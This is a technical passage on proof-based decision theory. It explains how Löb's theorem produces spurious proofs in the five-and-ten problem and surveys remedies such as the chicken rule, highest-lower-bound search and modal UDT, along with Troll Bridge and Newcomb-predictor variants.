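2. A returns only one value, so PA ⊢ A()=5 → A()≠10. A false statement implies anything, so PA ⊢ A()=5 → (A()=10 → U()=0).
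3. Steps 1 and 2 together give PA ⊢ A()=5 → P.
4. If P has a proof, the agent's search finds it, with x = 5 and y = 0, and the agent returns 5. PA can verify this from the agent's code, so PA ⊢ □P → A()=5.
5. Steps 3 and 4 give PA ⊢ □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ P.

The agent finds the proof and takes the 5. The agent does not take the 10, so "if it takes the 10, it gets 0" is true, and PA has proved nothing false. PA also proves A()=10 → U()=10. The two conditionals are consistent, and together they imply A()≠10. Step 4 assumes that the proof of P fits within the search limit, so the limit has to be high enough.

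In this world, P is true exactly when the agent takes the 5, because taking the 10 would yield 10 and make the second half of P false. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* points out that the agent's rule therefore amounts to "if I can prove that I will take the 5, I take the 5". The program that prints 1 once it has proved that it prints 1 works the same way. The result was harmless in that case, but a proof that an agent will do something is not a good reason for the agent to do it.

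More thinking or experience does not correct the error. The agent expects to get 5, gets 5, and never finds out what it would have got by taking the 10. Making the agent slightly unsure that it faces this problem doesn't help much either. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that is 95% sure can still reason the same way within that 95%. They also imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path. It reasons that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, which would have many other bad consequences. If this is why it goes left, it has made a similar mistake without proving anything.

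LessWrong's wiki entry *5-and-10* also describes the reverse problem. An agent concludes that it will never take the 5. This makes "if I take the 5, I get a million dollars" vacuously true, so the agent takes the 5. This cannot happen to an agent that acts only on proofs from a sound system, because it would have proved a false statement, that it won't take the 5. For such an agent, the danger is a proof that undervalues the action it rejects.

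### How the search order matters

The agent above needs a proof to take the 5 but takes the 10 by default. Benson-Tilsen studies a more even-handed agent with a halting oracle. For each action a, it tests the possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first u for which PA proves A()=a → U()=u. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility.

Suppose this agent tests 0 first for the 10, and tests 5 first for the 5. It goes wrong as follows:

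1. If PA proves A()≠10, then PA also proves A()=10 → U()=0, so the agent records 0 for the 10.
2. The agent records 5 for the 5, because PA proves A()=5 → U()=5.
3. So if PA proves A()≠10, the agent takes the 5. PA can follow this reasoning, which gives PA ⊢ □(A()≠10) → A()≠10.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A()≠10.

If the agent had tested utility 10 first for taking the 10, it would have recorded 10 in step 1, and the argument would have failed. Benson-Tilsen proves that this kind of agent always records either the first utility on an action's list or the true one. When the possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10 and the agent breaks ties in favor of taking the 10, it takes the 5 only if it tests utility 0 first for taking the 10 and a higher utility first for taking the 5.

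The argument also requires PA to prove facts about the order of the agent's search. Benson-Tilsen points out that if the argument worked for every order, it would also show that the agent takes the 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

### A hostile proof searcher

An agent might get its proofs from another program and check them before acting. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows that checking is not enough. The post credits Fallenstein with first noticing the threat from spurious proofs, and gives a concrete agent that falls for one:

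```
def U():
    if A(Q()) == 1:
        return 5
    return 10

def A(proof):
    if proof is a valid proof, for some a and u, that
        A(Q())=a → U()=u  and  A(Q())≠a → U()≤u:
        return a
    choose in some other way
```

Slepnev first tried writing the condition in terms of A(proof), but a proof cannot be long enough to contain a statement that quotes the whole proof. The agent's condition instead refers to the program Q, which outputs the proof and can be short even if the proof is long.

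Let X be the sentence "A(Q())=1 → U()=5, and A(Q())≠1 → U()≤5". The hostile version of Q searches through all proofs until it finds one of X, then returns it. If X has a proof, Q finds one, A accepts it and returns 1, and U returns 5, so both halves of X are true. PA can verify this, so it proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. The agent therefore takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

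The agent checked the proof correctly and never reached its other method of choosing, however good that method was. Slepnev concludes that valid arguments can make such an agent choose arbitrary actions, so its choice can depend on which valid arguments it receives.

A search can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Suppose U runs a long and complicated computation before it returns 10. The intended proof that action 2 is best gets longer because it has to establish what happens after the computation, while the spurious proof for action 1 stays about the same length because it can ignore that part of U. So a searcher that begins with the actions likely to have shorter proofs may find the spurious proof first. Demski and Garrabrant agree that an agent looking for short proofs first will take the 10 in the simple version of the problem, but may not when the world is harder to predict.

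Slepnev adds that if U returns 0 after the long computation, action 1 really is best, but the agent may choose it because of a spurious proof. A good result is therefore not evidence that the agent's reasoning was sound.

### Why a satisficer escapes and a meliorizer does not

Fallenstein considers a satisficer with a threshold of 7. This agent would need a proof of A()=5 → U()≥7 to take the 5. But if it took the 5, its utility would be 5, so PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, the agent can take only the 10, for which it has a short proof. A spurious proof that the 10 yields 0 would make no difference, because the agent does not compare the two actions.

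In Fallenstein's example, a meliorizer's fallback is to take the 10. It proves A()=5 → U()=5 and A()=10 → U()=1, so it switches to the 5. The second statement is true because the agent no longer takes the 10. The agent ends up with less than its fallback would have given it, which a meliorizer is supposed to avoid.

Soundness guarantees that the proved value is correct for the action the agent switches to, but not for the fallback it abandons. Agents with good fallbacks can therefore lose the most. If the fallback were the 5, switching would mean taking the 10, and PA could not have proved a wrong value for taking the 10. A designer who knows what the fallback is worth can avoid the problem by setting a fixed threshold just above that value, but this makes the agent a satisficer.

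### The chicken rule

The main repairs change what the agent does with its proofs, rather than taking the more obvious approach of recognizing spurious proofs and ignoring them. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested that "if P, then Q" is spurious when PA has a proof that P is false, or that Q is true, that is shorter than any proof of the conditional. Another participant replied that this test would also fall into Löbian traps if someone altered the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

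The *chicken rule*, which Nesov formulated in 2011, makes an agent immediately take any action that it proves it will not take. Slepnev and Nesov's agent uses a halting oracle to find out which sentences PA proves, and works in three steps:

1. If PA proves A()≠a for some action a, take a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a number u such that PA proves A()=a → U()=u.
3. Take the action with the highest u.

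Suppose PA proved A()=10 → U()=0 in the five-and-ten problem. PA also proves A()=10 → U()=10 from the code of U alone, so it would prove A()≠10. In step 1, the agent would then take an action that PA had proved it would not take. This is impossible if PA is sound, so PA proves only the true value for each action, and the agent takes the 10. The rule also blocks the Löb derivation, because a proof of P no longer leads the agent to take the 5.

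Because PA is sound, the agent never acts on step 1, but including the step in its program is enough to ensure that PA cannot rule out any action.

The agent takes the best action whenever PA is sound and proves a value for every action. PA cannot prove this guarantee, because proving that it proves no wrong values would amount to proving its own consistency. If PA proves no value for some action, Slepnev's agent gives up. One commenter suggested assigning such actions a utility of 0. Slepnev agreed that such a variation would work, but didn't want to call the agent optimal in a world where some actions have no provable utility.

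Benson-Tilsen has three complaints about the rule:

- The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, since it acts so as to make its choice unpredictable to PA.
- It is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.
- The rule does not extend easily to probabilities. The natural analogue is to take any action that has probability 0, but in one framework this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, a quantity smaller than every positive fraction.

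*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that spurious conclusions can get around the chicken rule. Imagine an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it, and never pictures a number at any other time. Suppose we prove from brain scans that the agent will picture 5, without first proving what it will choose. If it chose the 10, it would have to picture 10, which contradicts what we know about it. Anything follows from a contradiction, so we can prove that choosing the 10 would yield whatever we like. The post claims that the rule does not prevent this, because nobody has proved anything about the choice itself.

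But a proof that choosing the 10 leads to a contradiction is a proof that the agent does not choose the 10. If this reasoning can be carried out in PA, then PA proves A()≠10 and the chicken rule applies. The order of discovery doesn't matter, because the oracle determines whether a proof exists. The objection is stronger against an agent that checks only for short or direct proofs of A()≠a. It also applies when an outsider with extra information, such as the brain scans, reasons about the agent, because the chicken rule only covers proofs in the agent's own system.

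The post's broader and stronger complaint is that the rule avoids one contradiction without defining what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The rule also leaves some problems unsolved, such as Troll Bridge, where a bridge collapses under the agent only if PA is inconsistent.

### The length guard

The chicken rule in this form needs an oracle. In 2012, Slepnev proposed a version for an ordinary program that does not need a fixed limit on proof length either:

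1. Search for proofs of sentences of the form A()=a → U()=u until there is at least one for every action.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found in step 1. Search all proofs shorter than 10^L for a proof of A()≠a, for any action a. If there is one, take a.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest u found in step 1.

Suppose that in step 1 the agent finds a spurious proof of A()=10 → U()=0. A proof includes the statement it proves, and this one refers to the program U, so L is probably greater than the length of U's code. In a problem this simple, a limit of 10^L then leaves more than enough room for the intended proof of A()=10 → U()=10. Combining the two proofs gives a proof of A()≠10 that also fits within the limit. The agent finds it in step 2 and takes the 10, so PA has proved something false. So if PA is sound, the agent never finds the spurious proof in step 1.

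The agent sets the limit after seeing how long its first proofs are, so the guard adapts to the problem. One commenter asked why the limit had to grow so fast, since L + 1 might be enough to catch any argument that works by first proving A()≠a. Slepnev agreed that L + 1 should work in practice, but said a fast-growing limit made it easier to prove things about the agent. Nesov argued that a large margin ensures any rival argument is much longer than the one the agent acts on, rather than only slightly longer.

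The guarantee requires the intended proofs to be less than exponentially longer than the spurious ones. Slepnev expected the agent to fail otherwise, but had not found a specific example. The guarantee also depends on how the world program is written, since a different program that returns the same value may need a much longer proof. Slepnev accepted this, because two world programs that return the same value can pose different decision problems.

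The agent can run without an oracle in principle, but this is hardly practical. If the longest proof in step 1 has 1,000 symbols, step 2 covers proofs of nearly 10^1000 symbols. If PA proves no value for one of the actions, step 1 never ends.

### Choosing the highest proved lower bound

An agent can also tolerate spurious proofs if it uses only statements that they cannot exploit, such as lower bounds. The rule from *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* is to take the action with the highest proved bound:

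A() = the action a that maximizes max{u : □(A()=a → U()≥u)}.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent soon proves A()=10 → U()≥10. If it also finds a spurious proof that taking the 10 yields 0, it gains only a lower bound of 0, which has no effect because the agent keeps the higher bound.

To change the agent's choice, a spurious proof would have to give the 5 a bound above 10, such as A()=5 → U()≥20. But then the agent would take the 5, making the condition true and the conclusion false. Soundness is enough to protect the agent because the agent takes the action with the highest proven bound, and in a sound system that bound must then be correct.

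Upper bounds lack this protection, which is why two-sided intervals failed in Newcomb's problem. A low upper bound counts against an action, so the agent never takes the action that would make the bound false. Intervals were safe for comparing √2 + √3 with π because those values do not depend on what the agent chooses.

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent might stop searching after it proves an upper bound of 0 on the utility of taking the 10. If it kept searching, it would also prove a lower bound of 10. The two bounds cannot both hold if the agent takes the 10, so they prove A()≠10. The chicken rule is designed for this case, so intervals are safe when an agent uses both bounds and the rule.

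When there are finitely many possible outcomes, an agent can also search from the best outcome down. Soares and Fallenstein's agent takes the first action that PA proves would lead to the outcome it is considering, so it also picks the action with the highest proved value. *A simple approach to 5-and-10* reaches the same idea differently. Its agent collects every function from actions to utilities that PA proves correct. In the five-and-ten problem, one such function might assign a utility of 5 to taking the 5 and 0 to taking the 10, while the intended function assigns 5 and 10. The agent uses the highest utility assigned to each action, which gives 5 and 10, and so takes the 10.

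Soares and Fallenstein explain why searching from the top works. Suppose PA proves that the agent will not take some action a. PA then proves that a leads to the best outcome on the list, so the agent takes an action that PA proves leads to that outcome. If PA is sound, this action is not a, and the agent gets the best outcome. If PA does not rule out any action, the proofs the agent finds are genuine. Either way, the agent gets the best outcome that it can prove some action leads to.

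So some spurious proofs can remain, but only harmless ones. Suppose the possible outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, and the agent first checks whether taking the 10 leads to 10. PA proves that it does, so the agent takes the 10. PA can also prove that the agent takes the 10, and therefore that taking the 5 would lead to 10. This last result is misleading, but it does no harm because the agent already has the best outcome.

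Unlike an agent that follows the chicken rule, this one can sometimes predict its own choice. But suppose we add an outcome of 20 that no action leads to. To prove that the agent takes the 10, PA would first have to prove that PA has no proof that some action leads to 20. PA can't prove this, because it would imply PA's own consistency.

The chicken rule and the rule of searching from the highest utility down are closely related. Benson-Tilsen proves that an agent that tests a list of values for each action in a fixed order, and records one value per action, can be sure of choosing the best action only if every list starts with a value at least as high as any possible utility. If the lists start with the best possible outcome, the agent is in effect searching from the top. If they start with ∞, which no action can yield, PA can prove that an action leads to ∞ only by proving that the agent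 does not take it. The agent would then take an action marked ∞, as under the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen describes playing chicken as the only way to win, but the theorem covers only this class of agents. In the comments on *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, someone who had worked on the earlier models says that the researchers later realized they did not need a separate chicken rule.

The rule still requires either a halting oracle or a limit on the search. According to another comment there, nobody knows whether the five-and-ten problem returns when the agent searches only for proofs up to a maximum length. If the agent finishes its search and chooses the action with the highest proven bound, the soundness argument still applies, so it receives at least that bound. If the limit is too short to prove A()=10 → U()≥10, the agent may take the 5, whether or not it also finds a spurious proof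 about the 10.

A more serious limitation is that the method does not work for judging other agents. Soares and Fallenstein imagine using the search to find the best action for a program that always returns Low. Returning High, Med or Low would yield 3, 2 or 1, respectively. PA proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the yield is 3. If the search considers Med before High, it reports Med as the best action. An agent reasoning about itself refutes a false high value by acting on it, but this program returns Low whatever the search reports, so nothing refutes the error.

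### Substituting the action into the agent's code

All these repairs keep the formal conditional. A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* traces the problem to this choice. The commenter says researchers were using the logical "if" in place of the one in "what would happen if", and finds it unsurprising that this has limits.

*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* avoids the conditional by changing the agent's code. It treats the world as a function that takes an agent as input. To evaluate taking the 5, the agent considers a copy of itself, A₅, that takes the 5 in the current situation and otherwise works as before. A₁₀ is a similar copy that takes the 10. The agent then looks for proofs of statements of the form U(A₅)=x and U(A₁₀)=y.

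The proofs are short because both copies have a fixed output in this situation. PA proves U(A₅)=5 and U(A₁₀)=10, and if PA is consistent, it proves no other values. A spurious proof needs a condition that the agent could make false by acting differently, and these sentences have none. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* makes a similar proposal, in which the agent numbers its decisions so that each copy differs from the agent in only one decision.

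One commenter on *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* agreed that the method solves the five-and-ten problem, but replied that it is essentially causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by fixing the agent's output and leaving everything else alone. The method might therefore fail on other problems that proof-based agents were meant to solve. The commenter's examples include the absent-minded driver, who cannot tell two intersections apart, so a single decision applies at both.

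The post gives an example of this kind of failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the other player can read the agent's code and cooperates only if doing so makes the agent cooperate. The agent evaluates cooperation by considering a copy of itself that always cooperates. The other player's behavior makes no difference to this copy, so the other player defects and the copy gets 0. A copy that always defects gets 1, so the agent defects.

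The proposal's author defends it by arguing that an agent should not distinguish between reliably making a choice and having committed to it in advance. The author also said, in reply to the comparison with causal decision theory, that the goal was only a formalism in which very simple decisions work, and suggested that an extension might express updateless decision theory.

The substitution is hard to fault in the five-and-ten problem, because the agent's decision affects the world in only one place. In Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, the decision also affects the world through the predictor's program B. Substituting a new action into A leaves B unchanged, so the agent takes both boxes, just as it did when the action was an input. Fixing this would require finding B and substituting the action there too, but recognizing such copies was a large part of the proof search's purpose.

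## How well proof-based choice can perform

If its proof system is sound, an agent that searches from the best outcome down gets the best outcome that it can prove some action leads to. This may be much worse than the best outcome available. Provability logic gives us a setting in which we can calculate exactly what the agent does, and so see how much worse its outcome is.

### The agent as a modal fixed point

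GL, the logic of □ that describes what PA can prove about its own proofs, is well suited to agents that refer to themselves. If every p in a formula F(p) is inside a □, then there is a formula H, not containing p, such that GL proves H ↔ F(H). A program can compute H, and any other solution is provably equivalent to it. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved this fixed-point theorem in 1975.

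Henkin's sentence satisfies p ↔ □p, and the solution is any trivially true sentence. Gödel's sentence satisfies p ↔ ¬□p, and the solution is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent.

To describe an agent in GL, let Aᵢ be the sentence "the agent takes action i" and Uⱼ the sentence "outcome j occurs", with outcomes numbered from best to worst. The agent that searches from the best outcome down takes the action in the first pair of action and outcome for which PA proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ. In symbols,

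Aᵢ ↔ for some j, □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ), and ¬□(Aₖ → Uₗ) for every pair checked earlier.

If no pair passes, the agent takes action 1. The decision problem is a rule that determines the outcome from the agent's action. Substituting this rule for each U leaves a formula in which the agent's actions occur only inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one solution. Researchers call this agent *modal UDT*. Running it requires a halting oracle, but an ordinary program can calculate what it would do on problems stated in GL.

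### Extensional problems

In an extensional problem, two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. If P(A) stands for the outcome that the problem P gives an agent with actions A, this condition is

(A ↔ B) → (P(A) ↔ P(B)).

The problem is *provably extensional* if GL proves the condition. GL always does so when the problem refers to the agent's action only outside boxes, as in Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, which runs the agent.

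A predictor that relies on proofs can violate the condition. Suppose it fills the opaque box if and only if PA proves that the agent takes one box. One agent always takes one box. Another takes one box if PA is consistent and both boxes otherwise. PA is consistent, so both agents take one box, but PA can prove this only about the first. The first agent gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing.

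### The optimality theorem

Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem there is a true sentence φ with the following property. If modal UDT searches for proofs in PA + φ instead of PA, it gets the best outcome that any agent can get on that problem. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Because the problem is extensional, each action i leads to a fixed outcome f(i). Let φ be the sentence that lists these outcomes: an agent that simply takes action 1 gets f(1), an agent that simply takes action 2 gets f(2), and so on.
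2. Let b be an action with the best outcome. If modal UDT takes b, it gets the same outcome as an agent that simply takes b, which φ gives as f(b). PA + φ can follow this reasoning, so it proves that taking b leads to f(b).
3. The search therefore stops at this pair or an earlier one. If it stops earlier, the agent takes some other action that PA + φ proves leads to an outcome at least as good. Since PA + φ is sound, the agent really gets that outcome.

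The weak point is that φ in effect gives the agent the answers. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reduces what the agent needs to know. Modal UDT does at least as well as any rival decision theory that GL can express, provided that modal UDT's proof system can prove which action the rival takes and what outcome it gets, so the agent needs to know about only one action. The proof is nearly the same, because the rival's action and outcome form one of the pairs that the agent checks.

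A comment on that post shows that tailored axioms are unnecessary. Let PA+1 be PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. For any sentence built only from □, ⊥ and logical connectives, PA+n settles whether it is true once n is large enough. The facts in φ are all of this kind, so a strong enough consistency axiom can replace φ. According to the comment, Fallenstein checked that the result should also hold for the version of the agent that follows the chicken rule.

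### Evil problems

The required n depends on the problem, and no single n is enough for every problem. The LessWrong user drnickbone had argued that every decision theory fails on some fair problem, and Fallenstein turned this argument into a proof about modal agents. The proof constructs an "evil" problem for a given target agent. In this problem, an agent gets the second-best outcome if it takes the action the target would take in the same problem, and the best outcome if it takes any other action.

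The problem is extensional because what the target would do is a fixed mathematical fact, so the outcome depends only on the action taken. But the target always takes that action and gets the second-best outcome, while an agent that takes a different action gets the best.

Suppose the target is modal UDT using PA, there are two actions, and the outcomes are worth 10 and 5. PA proves that the target gets 5 whatever it does, so a proof that one of its actions leads to 10 would also show that it does not take that action. But the target would take the action if it found the proof, and PA would have proved something false. So the target finds no such proof and moves on to the outcome worth 5. It takes action 1 because it checks that action first, although action 2 would have yielded 10.

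An agent using PA+2 can prove that the target takes action 1, so it takes action 2 and gets 10. But another evil problem has this stronger agent as its target.

This is compatible with the optimality theorem because in the theorem we choose the axiom after seeing the problem, whereas in the evil construction someone designs the problem after seeing the agent, including its axioms. So every provably extensional problem has an axiom that is good enough for it, but no single axiom is good enough for all of them.

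One response is that an evil problem merely contains a mathematical question slightly too hard for its target. The winning agent knows something the target does not, but it does not necessarily choose more wisely. This seems right for the example above, where the two agents follow the same procedure and differ only in their axioms. On this view, evil problems reflect a limit on what one agent can know more than a flaw in searching for proofs.

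### A predictor with a stronger proof system

The optimality theorem does not cover problems in which a predictor searches for proofs about the agent, and in these problems extra computing power can hurt the agent. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a case due to Slepnev. The predictor uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that PA is sound, but it examines only proofs up to length N. The agent uses the weaker axioms of PA but can examine proofs of any length. The predictor fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent takes one box.

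The agent looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. Its reasoning leads to a bad result:

1. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can replay it and prove whether the box is full.
2. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and the agent takes both.
3. If the box is empty, PA proves that taking both yields $1,000 and does not prove that any action yields more, so the agent again takes both.
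4. ZFC can follow steps 1 to 3 in a short proof. The predictor therefore proves that the agent takes both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent gets $1,000. An agent that always took one box would get $1,000,000 if N is large enough for the predictor to prove that this agent takes one box.

The agent can work out the prediction without considering its own choice, so it treats the contents of the box as settled. It cannot prove that the prediction is correct, because PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent. A commenter suggested that taking both boxes might then be right, since an agent that cannot trust the predictor has no reason to expect its choice and the prediction to match. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves that taking one box yields $0 but does not also prove that it yields $1,000,000.

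Swapping the two proof systems fixes the problem. Now the agent searches ZFC proofs up to length N, and the predictor searches PA proofs of any length. PA can verify the result of the agent's finite search, and ZFC proves that PA is sound, so ZFC can prove that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000. It finds no proof that either choice yields $1,001,000, so it takes one box, and the predictor fills the box. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second Level Oracles* gets the same two results without length limits by giving a more powerful oracle to whichever side has the weaker axioms.

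A predictor with much stronger axioms than the agent may still fail to predict the agent's action. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* studies an agent that adds a consistency axiom after each failed search, so that later searches can prove that earlier ones failed. In one problem, action α yields 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes action β. PA+100 cannot rule out that it is itself inconsistent. If PA+100 were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that the agent takes β, and the agent would find a proof that α yields 10 and take α. So PA+100 never proves that the agent takes β. The post also describes a problem on which this agent does worse than one that always takes α.

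Another approach is to make the agent commit before it knows too much. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes that the agent briefly run a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and use it to choose a policy for acting on the results of longer reasoning. The post concedes that this offers little of the insight a real solution should provide.

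### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* presents a problem in which an agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is, and credits the results about the problem to Sam Eisenstat. Staying yields 0. Crossing yields 10, unless PA is inconsistent, in which case a troll blows up the bridge and crossing yields −10. Modal UDT stays, even though PA is consistent and crossing would therefore yield 10.

Since PA proves that staying yields 0 and that crossing never does, modal UDT crosses exactly if PA proves that crossing yields 10. Let C be "the agent crosses", and let P be "C → U = −10". The argument against crossing takes place inside PA until the last two steps:

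1. Suppose that P has a proof, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing yields 10, so □(C → U = 10).
3. Crossing cannot yield both 10 and −10. Together with □P, step 2 therefore gives □¬C.
4. PA can check the proof from step 2 and verify that an agent with this code crosses when it finds one. This gives □C.
5. Steps 3 and 4 give □⊥, so PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
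6. Steps 1 to 5 show that if P has a proof and the agent crosses, then U = −10. In other words, PA ⊢ □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ P.

The version in *Troll Bridge* applies Löb's theorem while assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general, because "if A, then □B → B" does not give us "if A, then B". For instance, A could be the sentence □B → B itself. The argument above avoids this gap by making the crossing assumption part of P before applying Löb's theorem.

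The fixed-point theorem gives the same answer. Crossing yields 10 if and only if PA is consistent, so the agent satisfies C ↔ □(C → ¬□⊥). The solution is □⊥. Substituting □⊥ for C on the right gives □(□⊥ → ¬□⊥), which simplifies to □¬□⊥. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA proves its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so □¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥. The agent therefore crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent, which is the only case where it should stay.

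The troll treats every agent that crosses the same way, so this version of the problem is extensional and the optimality theorem applies. The agent needs the axiom that PA is consistent. An agent using PA+1 can prove that crossing yields 10, so it crosses. But if the troll tests the consistency of PA+1 instead, the same argument shows that this agent won't cross either.

The agent acts only on proofs and cannot prove that the bridge is safe, so its refusal to cross is unsurprising. It is surprising that the agent proves that crossing leads to disaster, when it seems it should be uncertain. This is another spurious proof, since P is true only because the agent does not cross. Searching from the best outcome down usually makes such proofs harmless, but here PA has no proof of the correct value, 10, for the agent to find first.

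### Troll Bridge with probabilities

An agent that weighs risks should do better, since it could cross if it thought PA was probably consistent. *Troll Bridge* considers an agent that assigns probability 1 to whatever it can prove and 0 to whatever it can refute. It follows a probabilistic version of the chicken rule:

- If the probability of crossing is 0, it crosses.
- If the probability of staying is 0, it stays.
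- Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if they are equal.

The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first rule. The argument is shorter than before:

1. Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain that crossing yields −10, so it did not cross for the sake of expected utility. It must have crossed because of the first rule.
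3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing yields −10, then crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

The agent becomes certain of the explosion and stays. The size of the loss does not matter, because step 2 requires only that crossing be worse than staying. If the loss from the explosion were 0.000001 instead of 10, crossing would be worth the risk unless the probability of an explosion were above about 99.99999%. The agent would still refuse to cross, because its proof leads it to assign the explosion a probability of 1.

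Changing the rule for ties does not help much. If the agent crosses when the two actions are equal, the troll can blow up the bridge then too. According to the post, the agent does not need to know every logical consequence of its beliefs, as long as it believes the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. A commenter objected that "provable" must then mean "provable by this agent's limited search", which the ordinary version of Löb's theorem does not cover. Versions for limited searches exist, but they need extra assumptions, so the result is less secure for realistic agents.

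### Repeated crossings

Experience may not solve the problem, even if the agent has crossed a few times and seen the bridge hold. Suppose the agent faces the bridge repeatedly, and on a small fraction of rounds it explores by tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, or if PA is inconsistent.

Suppose there is a proof that crossing yields −10 on some round, and the agent crosses on that round. It knows that staying is better, so either it is exploring or its logic is inconsistent. The bridge blows up in both cases, so Löb's theorem again gives a proof that crossing yields −10. An agent based on logical induction may cross safely for a long time, getting 10 on each round, then find this proof and never choose to cross again.

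The new troll punishes exploration, which *Troll Bridge* argues is close to the chicken rule. One agent takes an action if the action's probability is 0, another if that probability is below some small ε, and a third takes the action at random with probability ε. All three methods keep the agent from ruling out an action completely, so that it can reason about the action or learn from it.

A reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards without proving anything, can also lose to a troll that punishes exploration. But if it initially expects crossing to go well, it crosses, gets 10, and keeps crossing. In Troll Bridge itself, initial optimism about crossing doesn't help, because the proof overrides it.

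### Is the refusal a mistake?

The objection to the agent's reasoning is that it is circular. The agent expects an explosion because crossing would show that its reasoning had failed, but the only evidence of failure would be that it crossed despite expecting an explosion. *Troll Bridge* compares this to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only weak players put their queen in danger, that a weak player would bungle the checkmate, and that the sacrifice is therefore a mistake.

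The post also compares the agent to one that follows *evidential decision theory*, which judges an action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. In a standard example, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to recommend not smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Similarly, crossing is evidence that PA is inconsistent but does not make it inconsistent.

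Several commenters defended the agent. One said it reasons roughly that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it has proved its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent, so the bridge blows up. Anyone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion. Another commenter agreed about the observer but denied that the agent should reason the same way when deciding what to do.

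The defense works for the agent that acts only on proofs, which cannot take calculated risks. It is much weaker for the probabilistic agent, which has no independent reason to think the bridge will blow up, yet gives up an almost certain 10 to avoid a loss of 0.000001. Abram Demski, who wrote *Troll Bridge*, made a similar distinction in the comments, allowing that the first agent might be sane but calling the second agent's reasoning completely wrong.

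The problem may also set too high a standard. Agents need something like the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, according to the post. If every such rule leaves agents vulnerable to some troll, we may have to accept that.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* is more hopeful. It separates what the agent expects on learning that it will cross from what it expects crossing would lead to. Evidential decision theory treats these two expectations as one. The second is a *counterfactual* expectation, one about what would happen under an action the agent may not take. The post argues that the two should agree in practice, because otherwise someone could offer the agent a set of bets that it would accept but that would be certain to lose money. But the agent should not calculate one from the other.

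Suppose the agent decides by its counterfactual expectations, which are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. If it has proved that crossing is bad and crosses anyway, its logic need not have failed, because it may have crossed in the expectation of getting 10. The argument therefore can't derive the explosion, so Löb's theorem can't be used to prove that crossing is bad. The agent crosses, and its two expectations for crossing can both be 10.

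This shows that an agent could pass the test without ignoring any proof it finds. But the post does not construct such an agent, and a commenter objected that setting the expectation for crossing to 10 does not explain how the agent should arrive at that value. A full solution would need a rule for learning counterfactual expectations that is loose enough to block the argument but strict enough to keep the two expectations equal in practice.

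### Ranking counterfactuals by the length of their proofs

One attempt at such a rule compared the lengths of proofs. At a MIRI workshop, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that B would really happen if A were true when "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not B". This fits the simple five-and-ten problem, where the proof that taking the 10 yields 10 is very short and a proof that it yields anything else has to go through the agent's own code.

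Eisenstat refuted the conjecture with a problem that later became Troll Bridge. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, action 2 yields 5, while action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that this yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. By the same reasoning as for the bridge, PA proves A()=1 → U()=0. It does not prove A()=1 → U()≠0, because PA cannot prove its own consistency, and if it were inconsistent, the agent would take action 1 and get 0. Because only the first conditional has a proof, the conjecture implies that action 1 would have yielded 0, when in fact it would have yielded 10.

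The result holds even when PA proves both conditionals. If the agent searches only proofs up to length n, the misleading conditional has a proof whose length grows only with the logarithm of n. PA also proves A()=1 → U()=10, through a proof that traces the agent's computation and shows that it takes action 2. But that proof must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

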